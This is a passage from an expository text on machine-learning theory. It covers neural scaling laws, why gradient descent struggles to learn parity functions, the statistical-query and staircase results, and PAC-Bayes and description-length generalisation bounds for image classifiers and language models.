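Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how the loss of a language model falls with more text when neither model size nor computation is the bottleneck. Such a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The theory uses two properties of the text:

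- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls like n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards a limit like n^(−γ).

With P tokens of training text, the sampling error in an estimated correlation is about 1/√P. The model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance n* at which n*^(−β) is about P^(−1/2), so n* grows like P^(1/(2β)). Suppose the model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within this distance. Its loss is then close to the uncertainty that remains given n* tokens, and the part of the loss above the limit falls like

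n*^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text should let the model use about 3.7 times as much context and cut the loss above the limit by about 35 per cent. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and found learning curves consistent with both predictions. When they fitted up to ten points of the TinyStories curve and all eight points of the WikiText curve, the confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted ranges.

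Long contexts are too varied to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, which means the prediction does not come from raw text alone. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory predicts only the exponent, not the loss itself. The useful context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, and it is unknown whether the same law holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

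Whether the assumption of fast learning within the available context holds also depends on the architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows quickly with their length. A fixed-kernel theory is therefore a poor guide to language models, which learn features such as syntax during training.

### A prediction is not a guarantee

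Unlike a PAC bound, the kernel formulas give only an average over training samples, and they rely on an approximation that can fail. Researchers have constructed examples where it fails and found it slightly wrong for some noisy problems with few input dimensions. If the approximation fails on a new problem, the formulas don't limit how far the prediction can be from the truth. Someone who needs assurance about a particular medical classifier would do better to test it on examples set aside from training.

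The error formula also requires the target's coefficients, which nobody knows before seeing labels. But it can provide more information than a validation set, which measures the error of one trained predictor. Karkada and colleagues could use one estimate of the coefficients to predict the errors of several kernels at many sample sizes, including sizes at which they had not yet trained anything.

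With a positive ridge, the training error can be enough to estimate the test error. The formulas imply that the average test error is (nκ/δ)² times the average training error, whatever the target. In the example with 100 examples, a ridge of δ = 1 raises κ to about 0.0217, so the test error is about 4.7 times the training error. We can compute this factor from the kernel and unlabelled inputs, but the resulting estimate of the test error is only as reliable as the Gaussian approximation.

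## Which functions can gradient descent learn, and from which data?

The kernel formulas, like PAC theory, describe learning in terms of the number of examples. But training can also fail because it takes too many steps, even if the sample contains enough information. For example, an algebraic method learns parity functions quickly from a small sample, while gradient descent makes almost no progress on them.

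### Parities are easy with algebra

A parity function, as in the earlier example about tight bounds, returns whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. There are 2^n parity functions on strings of n bits, one for each set of positions. For 30 bits, the bound for finite classes shows that 508 examples are enough to reach an error of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

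An efficient learner treats each example as an equation. Let cᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Suppose the strings have three bits, and the labels are "odd" for 110, "even" for 011 and "odd" for 010. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, this means

c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 0, c₂ = 1.

The only solution is (0, 1, 1), so the hidden set is the second and third positions. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to remove unknowns, solves such systems quickly even for long strings. With 40 uniformly random strings of 30 bits, the solution is unique with probability above 99.9 per cent.

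The method depends on clean labels. As Blum, Kalai and Wasserman explain in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, adding equations also adds their errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the sum of ten labels is correct only 50.05 per cent of the time.

### Gradients barely depend on the parity

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to learn random parities of uniformly random bit strings. The layer had ten units per input bit, enough to represent every parity. Parities were harder to learn on longer strings, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

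The gradient shows why. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let h be the parity, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the rate at which that output changes with one particular weight. For the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient for that weight, averaged over all inputs, is

(average of p(x)g(x)) − (average of h(x)g(x)).

Only the second term depends on the parity, and it measures the correlation between h and g. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, like perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, the squares of g's correlations with all 2^n parities add up to the mean square of g. The average squared correlation is therefore 1/2^n of that mean square.

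With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the parity is typically about 1/33,000 of the size of g. Sampling noise hides such a small signal unless the learner averages over about a billion examples, roughly the number of 30-bit strings. The calculation holds at any fixed setting of the weights and for any architecture, so a wider or deeper network does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the difficulty comes from not knowing which parity is the target. A designer who knows the hidden set in advance can choose a network that suits it.

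This calculation does not prove that SGD must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that an algorithm can reconstruct a parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. For example, for a linear model whose weights are all zero, the gradient of the squared loss on a single example is −y times the input x, where y is the label. The algorithm can read x and y off each gradient, then use Gaussian elimination to recover the parity. The parity is lost only when averaging and rounding hide the individual examples.

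### Learning from averages

In the early 1990s, Michael Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* introduced the *statistical-query* (SQ) model, in which the learner sees only averages. The learner names a property of labelled examples and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of the probability that a random example has the property. In the medium-build task, it could ask what fraction of men weigh over 180 pounds and have the label "yes". Anyone with about 1/τ² examples can answer such a query by counting.

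An SQ learner is efficient if the number of queries and 1/τ are both at most polynomial in n. Without a lower bound on τ, a single answer could carry a very large amount of information. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) still uses this definition of efficiency.

Kearns wanted algorithms that tolerate noise. If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, every correlation with the label shrinks by 20 per cent, and the learner can correct for this. Kearns proved that every class with an efficient SQ learner also has an efficient PAC learner that tolerates random label noise at any rate below one half. Rectangles are one such class. The learner that outputs the smallest rectangle around the "yes" labels fails under noise, because one wrong label can stretch the rectangle. An SQ learner divides each scale into intervals and looks for the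 first and last interval in which a noticeable share of men are of medium build.

Parities have no efficient SQ learner. Kearns showed that, for any query on uniform inputs, the variance of the true answer across parities is at most 1/2^(n+2). The SQ oracle can therefore answer each query with the average over all parities, which is within the tolerance for nearly every parity and so reveals almost nothing about which one is the target.

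The **SQ dimension** generalises this argument. In *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, Reyzin (2020) defines it, for a class and a distribution D, as the largest d such that the class contains d functions with pairwise correlations between −1/d and 1/d. The correlation of two functions is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree. A theorem from 1994 states that a learner with tolerance at least τ needs at least

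(dτ² − 1)/2

queries to do noticeably better than guessing. On uniform inputs, parities have an SQ dimension of 2^n. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, a learner would need at least 6 × 10²³ queries. The number is so large because any one query can have a noticeable correlation with only about two million parities, so an answer of zero rules out no more than that.

The VC dimension of parities is only n, so it does not determine how many queries a learner needs. Reyzin notes that the gap between the VC and SQ dimensions of parities is about as wide as it can be, since a class of VC dimension d has an SQ dimension of at most 2^(O(d)). Small decision trees also lack an efficient SQ learner, because they can encode parities of a few bits.

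### When SGD can do more than average

SGD uses gradients averaged over a batch, and these averages resemble answers to statistical queries. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out when this resemblance limits what SGD can learn. In their model, each step draws b new examples, averages their gradients and rounds each coordinate to a multiple of ρ, with some leeway in the rounding. The table describes learning with polynomial resources when the theorist may choose the network.

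| Batch size b and precision ρ | What SGD can learn |
|---|---|
| bρ < 1/8 | Everything that PAC learners can |
| bρ² well above log n | Only what SQ learners can |
| In between | At least what SQ learners can; the upper limit is unknown |

If ρ is 1/1,024, SGD can match PAC learning with batches of up to 127 examples, but is limited to SQ learning with batches of more than about a million times log n examples.

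Fine precision helps because the average of b zeros and ones is always a multiple of 1/b, so a learner can recover the exact number of ones. It can count how many strings in a batch start with 1, then how many in a new batch start with 10, and so on. Once only one string matches, the learner can read off the whole example. In a very large batch, the batch average differs from the average over the distribution by only about 1/√b. Rounding then hides this difference, so the learner gets no information about individual examples.

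Gradient descent on a full sample of m examples, without random batches, can also match PAC learning if ρ is below 1/(8m). For 50,000 examples, 19 bits of precision are enough.

The positive result requires a network built specially for each PAC algorithm. Part of the network computes the algorithm's next query from the answers so far. Each query has its own weight, whose gradient equals the answer, so one SGD step stores the answer in that weight. To learn parities, the network would carry out Gaussian elimination, and SGD would only supply the data. Abbe and colleagues write that such a network "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice".

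They also explain why no single network could learn everything that is PAC learnable. If a computer can evaluate a function f quickly, the class containing only f is PAC learnable by a program that ignores its data and outputs f. A network that matched every PAC learner would therefore have to learn every such function, which is impossible if secure cryptography exists.

### The same parities on other inputs

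An ordinary network can learn parities if the inputs give it a better signal. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) considered parities of an odd number k of hidden bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1 up to a scaling factor. Half of their inputs were uniformly random. In the other half, the k hidden bits were either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits were random.

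When the hidden bits are equal, their product equals each of them, because k is odd. Each hidden bit therefore matches the label on 75 per cent of inputs, whereas every other bit matches it on half. The first gradient step gives many units large weights on the hidden bits and almost no weight on the others. A combination of these units can compute the label, which depends only on how many of the hidden bits are +1.

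Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer reaches small error on these inputs. They also proved that a linear classifier on any fixed set of features fails on some of these parities unless the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential in k. The proof for the network uses gradients averaged over the whole distribution, so it does not rely on reading individual examples.

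However, the inputs in this theorem are unusually helpful. Each parity has its own input distribution, in which any two hidden bits are equal 75 per cent of the time, so someone could find the hidden bits without any labels. The theorem also requires very long strings, because k can grow no faster than the tenth root of n. If the constant in this bound is 1, five hidden bits require strings of almost ten million bits.

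### Staircases

The target function can provide a signal even when the inputs are uniform. Suppose there are d coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare two targets that depend on the same three unknown coordinates:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

A kernel that treats all 1,000 coordinates alike needs about 150 million examples to recover 90 per cent of the term x₁x₂x₃, regardless of which target function contains it. The argument is the same as for products of two coordinates.

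In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied networks with one hidden layer in the rich regime, where training changes the features. They trained the networks with one-pass SGD, which uses each example in only one step. Such a network can learn the sum from a number of examples proportional to d, but that many examples are not enough to learn the product alone.

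The signal for the weight on a coordinate xᵢ is the average of the target times xᵢ times the slope of the unit's activation function. At the start, the slope hardly depends on the input, so only coordinates that individually correlate with the target receive a clear signal. When the target is the sum, the term x₁ provides this signal for x₁. As the weight on x₁ grows, the slope comes to depend on x₁, and the term x₁x₂ then provides a signal for x₂. The signal for x₃ arises in the same way. When the target is the product alone, no coordinate individually correlates with it, so this process never starts.

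A target has the **merged-staircase property** if its products can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new coordinate. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term introduces two coordinates. By symmetry, the weights on x₂ and x₃ grow at a rate proportional to their current value. In the limit of large d, they effectively start at zero, so they stay at zero.

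Abbe and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the property is necessary and almost sufficient for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. Exceptions such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ have a symmetry that training cannot break, but choosing the coefficients at random avoids such exceptions.

### How large a leap costs

The staircase property gives only a yes or no answer. To estimate how long the harder targets take, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined the **leap complexity** of a function. Put its products in the order that keeps the largest jump as small as possible, where a jump is the number of new coordinates that a product introduces. The leap L is the size of that largest jump. They conjecture that one-pass SGD on an ordinary fully connected network needs about

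d^max(L − 1, 1)

steps, up to logarithmic factors, for almost all choices of coefficients.

| Target | Leap | Steps | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | A thousand |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d | A thousand |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | A million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | A billion |

The last column omits constants and logarithms. Adding the term x₁x₂ to x₁x₂x₃x₄ makes the target more complicated but cuts the number of steps by a factor of about a million.

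Gradient descent needs this many examples because the random starting weights have a size of about 1/√d. To produce a signal for x₁ from x₁x₂x₃, a unit must already respond to both x₂ and x₃, and the strength of that combined response is only 1/√d × 1/√d, or 1/d. Detecting a signal of that size above the noise takes about d² examples. A product of k coordinates gives a signal of d^(−(k−1)/2) and takes d^(k−1) examples. The random parities in the 30-bit experiment are extreme cases of the same problem because they involve about 15 bits on average.

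In an experiment with 100 coordinates, the target was a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, where each product included all the coordinates of the one before. The network learned the products in that order, with a long plateau in test error before each drop. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using a network with one hidden layer and a modified form of SGD that trains the layers separately.

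### Using the same batch twice

One-pass SGD has these limits partly because each label enters the gradient only once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) showed that gradient descent can overcome them by using the same batch just twice. It then achieves a positive correlation with the target for a much broader class of functions than staircases, and can outperform one-pass SGD trained on more data.

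A short calculation suggests why. The first step adds to the weights a multiple of each input times its label. This shifts the network's output on each example in proportion to that example's label, so the gradient at the second step contains the square of the label. The square may correlate with a single coordinate or direction even if the label does not. For a parity, however, the squared label is always 1 and provides no new signal. Some other highly symmetric functions also remain hard to learn.

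It is an open question how much reusing examples can reduce the sample size in general. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that the smallest possible sample size is about d^max(L/2, 1). For x₁x₂x₃ with 1,000 coordinates, that would reduce the sample from about a million examples to about 32,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Training on intermediate steps

Another way to make a parity learnable is to provide labels for parts of the calculation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this with sets of k small images, each showing a sloping line. The label of a set was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. Networks trained only on this label learned much more slowly than networks that also received the slope of each line, and for larger k the label-only networks made no progress. This was despite their having 20,000 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the other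 networks.

Language models can get similar help from *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before an answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of k hidden bits. Without intermediate labels, any gradient method with finite precision needs many steps. If the loss also covers intermediate parities, such as x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ on the way to x₁x₂x₃x₄, a single gradient update can be enough.

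That result relies on *teacher forcing*, where the model receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. Kim and Suzuki also proved efficient learning when the model had to generate the whole chain itself, but only with additional data that let it check its intermediate steps. In both cases the intermediate labels reveal a lot about the hidden set, so whoever supplies them must already know how to break the problem down.

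### Learnable classes and trained networks

Efficient PAC learnability of a class is neither sufficient nor necessary for a particular network to learn a function in it. An efficient algorithm can PAC learn parities, but an ordinary network fails on them at 30 bits. If secure cryptography exists, no efficient algorithm can learn the class of all functions that networks of moderate size compute, but SGD quickly learns one function in that class, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

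Any function belongs to many classes. The product x₁x₂x₃ belongs to a class with no other members, which is trivially learnable, and to the class of all functions of d coordinates, which takes exponentially many examples to learn. Neither fact is enough to predict how long SGD will take to find the product. If the conjecture is right, the leap gives an estimate, but only for uniform or Gaussian inputs, fully connected networks and one pass through the data.

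## How informative are bounds computed for a particular trained network?

Leap complexity and the kernel formulas predict learning on idealised data. For a particular network trained on photographs or text, theorists can instead compute an upper bound on its risk from the network and its training sample. VC bounds and most norm bounds are too loose to show that the network does better than guessing. Most of the bounds that do show this depend on how short a description of the network can be.

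### A bound from the length of a description

Suppose a network fits in a file of C bits, and we chose the program that turns files into networks before seeing the data. For a single network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability that its risk exceeds its empirical risk on m examples by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²).

To cover every possible file at once, we divide the permitted probability of failure, δ, among the files, much as structural risk minimisation divides it among classes. The files of length C together get δ/C², for C = 2, 3 and so on, and these shares add up to less than δ. There are 2^C files of length C, so each gets δ/(C² × 2^C). Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the **description-length bound**. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

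gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives the same expression from a code in which no file is the beginning of another.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-bit description of the network bounds the gap at 8.4 percentage points. A million-bit description gives a bound of 263 points, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 100. The bound reaches 100 points at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. To get a nonvacuous bound for the small Inception network from the random-label experiments, we would have to describe the network with less than one bit for every eleven parameters.

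### The PAC-Bayes theorem

The shares of δ act as a *prior*, a probability distribution P over networks that we fix before seeing the data. The bound for a network h grows with ln(1/P(h)), so it is tighter for networks with high prior probability, given the same training error. **PAC-Bayes** bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea to a random predictor that draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction.

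For losses between 0 and 1, the version in Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, is as follows. For every data distribution and every prior P, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, all distributions Q satisfy

average risk under Q ≤ average empirical risk under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. It is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. If Q always picks the same network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) obtains a description-length bound from this special case.

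Randomness helps because weights that can be imprecise add little to the KL divergence between Q and the prior, which appears in the bound. Suppose the prior for one weight is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and Q is a narrower Gaussian with the same mean. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to about 0.001, Q needs a standard deviation of 0.001, and the weight adds 6.4 nats to the divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the network tolerates a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight adds only 0.3 nats. A network in a flat region of low loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, can therefore have a much better bound than one would expect from its number of parameters.

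The theorem is distribution-free, but the value of the bound depends on the data and on the prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which the learner chooses an instruction for a language model instead of network weights. The task was to detect hate speech, and the prior was the probability that a language model would produce the instruction. The negative log-probability of "Does this input contain hate speech?" was 39.6 nats when the language model had no context and 26.9 nats when it was first given a sentence describing the task. Madras and colleagues then searched for the instruction with the best bound under each prior. Adjusted to 160 examples, the limit on error was 73 per cent with the first prior and 47 per cent with the second, which is slightly better than guessing. The errors on test data were 15 and 11 per cent.

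### Image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained error bounds better than guessing for overparameterised networks. They divided 55,000 MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks with SGD. Then they added Gaussian noise to every weight and used gradient descent to minimise the bound, adjusting both the weights and the amount of noise. The bound's prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights, which do not depend on the data.

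| | 471,000 parameters, true labels | 2.4 million parameters, true labels | 472,000 parameters, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error after SGD | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Test error of the noisy network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence, in nats | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Limit on the noisy network's risk | 16.1% | 22.3% | Vacuous |

This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. It also grows slowly with network size, since five times as many parameters raised the divergence by only two-thirds. The formula above would give about 24 per cent for the smaller network, but Dziugaite and Roy reached 16.1 per cent with a sharper version of the theorem, which helps most when the training error is close to zero.

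The bound applies to the noisy network after the extra optimisation, not to the network that SGD produced. It is about five times the noisy network's actual error, whereas a bound based on the 10,000 test images would exceed the measured error by only about half a percentage point.

Zhou and colleagues used standard tools to compress networks for harder tasks. For MNIST with all ten digits, they removed 98.5 per cent of the weights of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network, and rounded the rest to a small set of values. Allowing for noise in the weights reduced the effective size from 8.1 to 6.2 kilobytes. The limit on error was 46 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. For ImageNet, the limit on error was 96.5 per cent for a compressed network with an effective size of 350 kilobytes. Guessing has an error of 99.9 per cent, and the pruned network's error on validation images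 was about 40 per cent. Both guarantees apply to the compressed network with noise in its weights.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues improved these figures in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They trained networks within a small random subspace of the possible weights and rounded the coordinates, so the limit again applies to a compressed network. On MNIST the description shrank to 0.38 kilobytes and the limit fell to 11.55 per cent. On ImageNet the description shrank by 87 per cent, to 46.3 kilobytes, but the limit fell only to 94.1 per cent. The square-root formula would allow a gap of about 32 points for a file of that size, which suggests that the compressed network misclassified at least 60 per cent of its training images.

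### Language models

Language models present two further difficulties for these bounds. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, has no upper limit. Theorists solve this by *smoothing* the predictions, which means mixing in a small probability for every token in the vocabulary. Neighbouring tokens are also not independent. If we instead treat whole documents as the examples, a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than examples.

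In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues published a non-vacuous document-level bound, but it required compressing the model more than a hundredfold. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that this compression "cripples model performance".

Finzi and colleagues instead count every token as an example. Their bound concerns how well the model would predict the next token in each context from the training text if that token were drawn again from the distribution that generated the text. They apply it to models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

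With 3 bits per parameter, such a model has about a tenth of a nat of description for each training token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the limit on the loss exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token:

- 1.2 nats for the length of the description;
- 0.5 for smoothing;
- 0.1 for rounding the parameters;
- 0.03 for the variation in the loss from token to token.

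A typical training loss is about 2 nats, so the limit is about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45.

For the Pythia family of language models, with 4 bits per parameter, the bound fell as the models grew. This excludes the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed. The decrease came from lower training loss, smaller rounding errors and less variation in the loss. The description-length term did not contribute, because the number of bits per training token was the same at every size.

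Finzi and colleagues also measured a model's information content from its training curve. In their method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text token by token, coding each token with the current model, and both then train on it. The receiver ends up with the text and the trained model. Subtracting the number of bits needed to code the text with the finished model from the total sent gives an estimate of the information in the model, equal to the area between the training curve and its final level. This area grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token fell as models grew. Counting bits gave better bounds at the sizes they tested, but the trends cross somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

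The guarantee covers only the smoothed and rounded model's predictions in contexts from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown why the training curve has this shape, and so have not shown why the model contains so little information.

### Fine-tuning with a file of less than a kilobyte

The tightest of these bounds for language models cover only the last stage of training. Zhu and colleagues studied *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a language model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. They started from the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B and trained a large adapter (a set of adjustments to the frozen model) as a teacher. Then they trained a tiny adapter, the student, to imitate the teacher on answers the student had generated.

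The student's adapter consists of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Anyone who has the original model can rebuild the student from a file of less than a kilobyte. The table shows the bounds that Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives for their file sizes at 95 per cent confidence.

| Tasks | Number of training tasks | Description, in bits | Points between bound and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
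| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These distances agree with the 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's measured accuracy, so the student must have learned something that carries over to new tasks of the same kind. About 2.2 points of each distance arise because Zhu and colleagues estimated accuracy on the training tasks from a random sample of 4,096 of those tasks.

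The bound applies to the student, which kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. Describing the teacher would take, on average, nearly 15,000 times as many bits as describing the student. The theorem also adds nothing to the bound for the four billion parameters of the original model, because it treats them as fixed before the sample is drawn. This is valid only if the original model's training data did not include the same tasks, which is hard to check when the tasks come from public collections.

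### Certifying the original network

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify the network that people actually use. Like Negrea and colleagues, they work through a surrogate, here a second trained network with a good bound of its own. Whenever the original network makes an error, either the surrogate makes an error too or the two networks disagree. Hence

risk of the original ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

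Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. Bazinet and colleagues computed 99 per cent confidence bounds for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Limit, using a surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Limit, using a compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
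| Limit, using a PAC-Bayes surrogate with noisy weights | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Norm-based bound without a surrogate | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |

The error bound for the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate was about 20 per cent, and its disagreement with the original network added another 15 points. Much of this addition overstates the original network's error, because the original was more accurate than the surrogate and so was often right when the two disagreed. But without labels, the bound has to count every disagreement as a possible error.

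The best limits in the table came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, which gives an ordinary test-set bound with no penalty for complexity. Even the compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 got most of its accuracy from initial training on half of the data, which the theorem's bit count excludes. Bazinet and colleagues note that the remaining training improved it only marginally, if at all. The second half of the data therefore served mainly as a test set.

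The inequality is also useful in practice, even without a good bound for either network. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models to 4 bits and showed that, with the better rounding method for each model, the rounding could raise the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) also certify original models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty in their bound depends on how many of these features are active anywhere in a collection of text. Using 70,000 new sequences, they obtained bounds of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for guessing uniformly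 at random.

The models and autoencoders were fixed before this text arrived, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly. For GPT-2 Small, it would give a bound within 0.08 bits of the measured loss of about 7 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept that this direct bound is tighter, but argue that it gives no insight into the model's structure. Their own evidence for such insight is weak, because 24,399 of the 24,576 features in GPT-2's dictionary were active, so leaving out the inactive ones hardly simplified the description. Most of the 7-bit penalty comes from a loose inequality for counting the possible sets of features. An exact count would reduce the penalty to about 1.4 bits.

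### A validation set is usually tighter

A bound computed from a validation set does not require a description of the network, because the network does not depend on the validation examples. If we hold back 5,000 of 50,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between validation error and risk to 1.7 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The description-length bound on all 50,000 examples would match this only if we could describe the network in 29 bits.

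The same comparison holds for the recent work. Testing Zhu and colleagues' mathematics student model on 4,096 new tasks, with 64 answers to each, would guarantee its accuracy to within 2.4 percentage points instead of 10.9, and the same test would work for the teacher model. Bazinet and colleagues used about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. With labels for those images, they could have bounded the original network's error at about 6.5 per cent.

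Holding back data leaves the network with fewer training examples. A bound computed on the training sample avoids this, which matters most when labels are scarce, but the bound is also weakest on small samples. Using a validation set repeatedly to choose among models can also make it less reliable. If the choice is among 1,000 models fixed in advance, a union bound raises the 1.7 points to 3.1, which is still far below most of the bounds in this section.

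As Gastpar and colleagues argued, however, a validation set only measures a network's success after training. It doesn't explain that success. The case for description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds therefore depends on whether they explain why the network succeeds.

### What a good number shows

A low bound proves that the certified predictor has low risk, unless the sample was unlucky. It also rules out mere memorisation of the sample, since a short file cannot store many arbitrary labels. Zhou and colleagues found a related effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random. Every network still fit its training data after half its weights were removed, but under heavier pruning, networks trained with more random labels lost accuracy faster.

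The bound does not depend on how the predictor was found. Zhu and colleagues would have had the same guarantee if they had drawn the same 3,984 numbers at random. They can therefore let the large teacher explore without restriction, because only the student's description counts towards the bound. When they trained the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 per cent lower on average. The format of the description was the same, so the difference arose mainly because imitation found a better adapter, which the theorem does not explain.

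A bound can also be low without explaining why the original network generalises. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, analysed the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The compressed networks had a high training error, which rose towards their test error as the sample grew, while the divergence from the prior hardly changed. A network that fits its sample badly can easily have a small gap between training and test error. The original networks fit their samples almost perfectly, so Zhang and Louis argue that such a bound measures the quality of the compression more than why the original networks generalise.

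They also tested whether measures computed from trained weights change when the test error changes. One widely used PAC-Bayes measure had almost the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10. Not every PAC-Bayes bound fails this way. When Dziugaite and Roy optimised the noise for each network, they found a 39-fold difference in divergence between true and random labels. Measures based on the size of the weights also failed. Lowering the learning rate of the Adam optimiser from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one of them, the path norm, about a millionfold on small samples, with little effect on test error.

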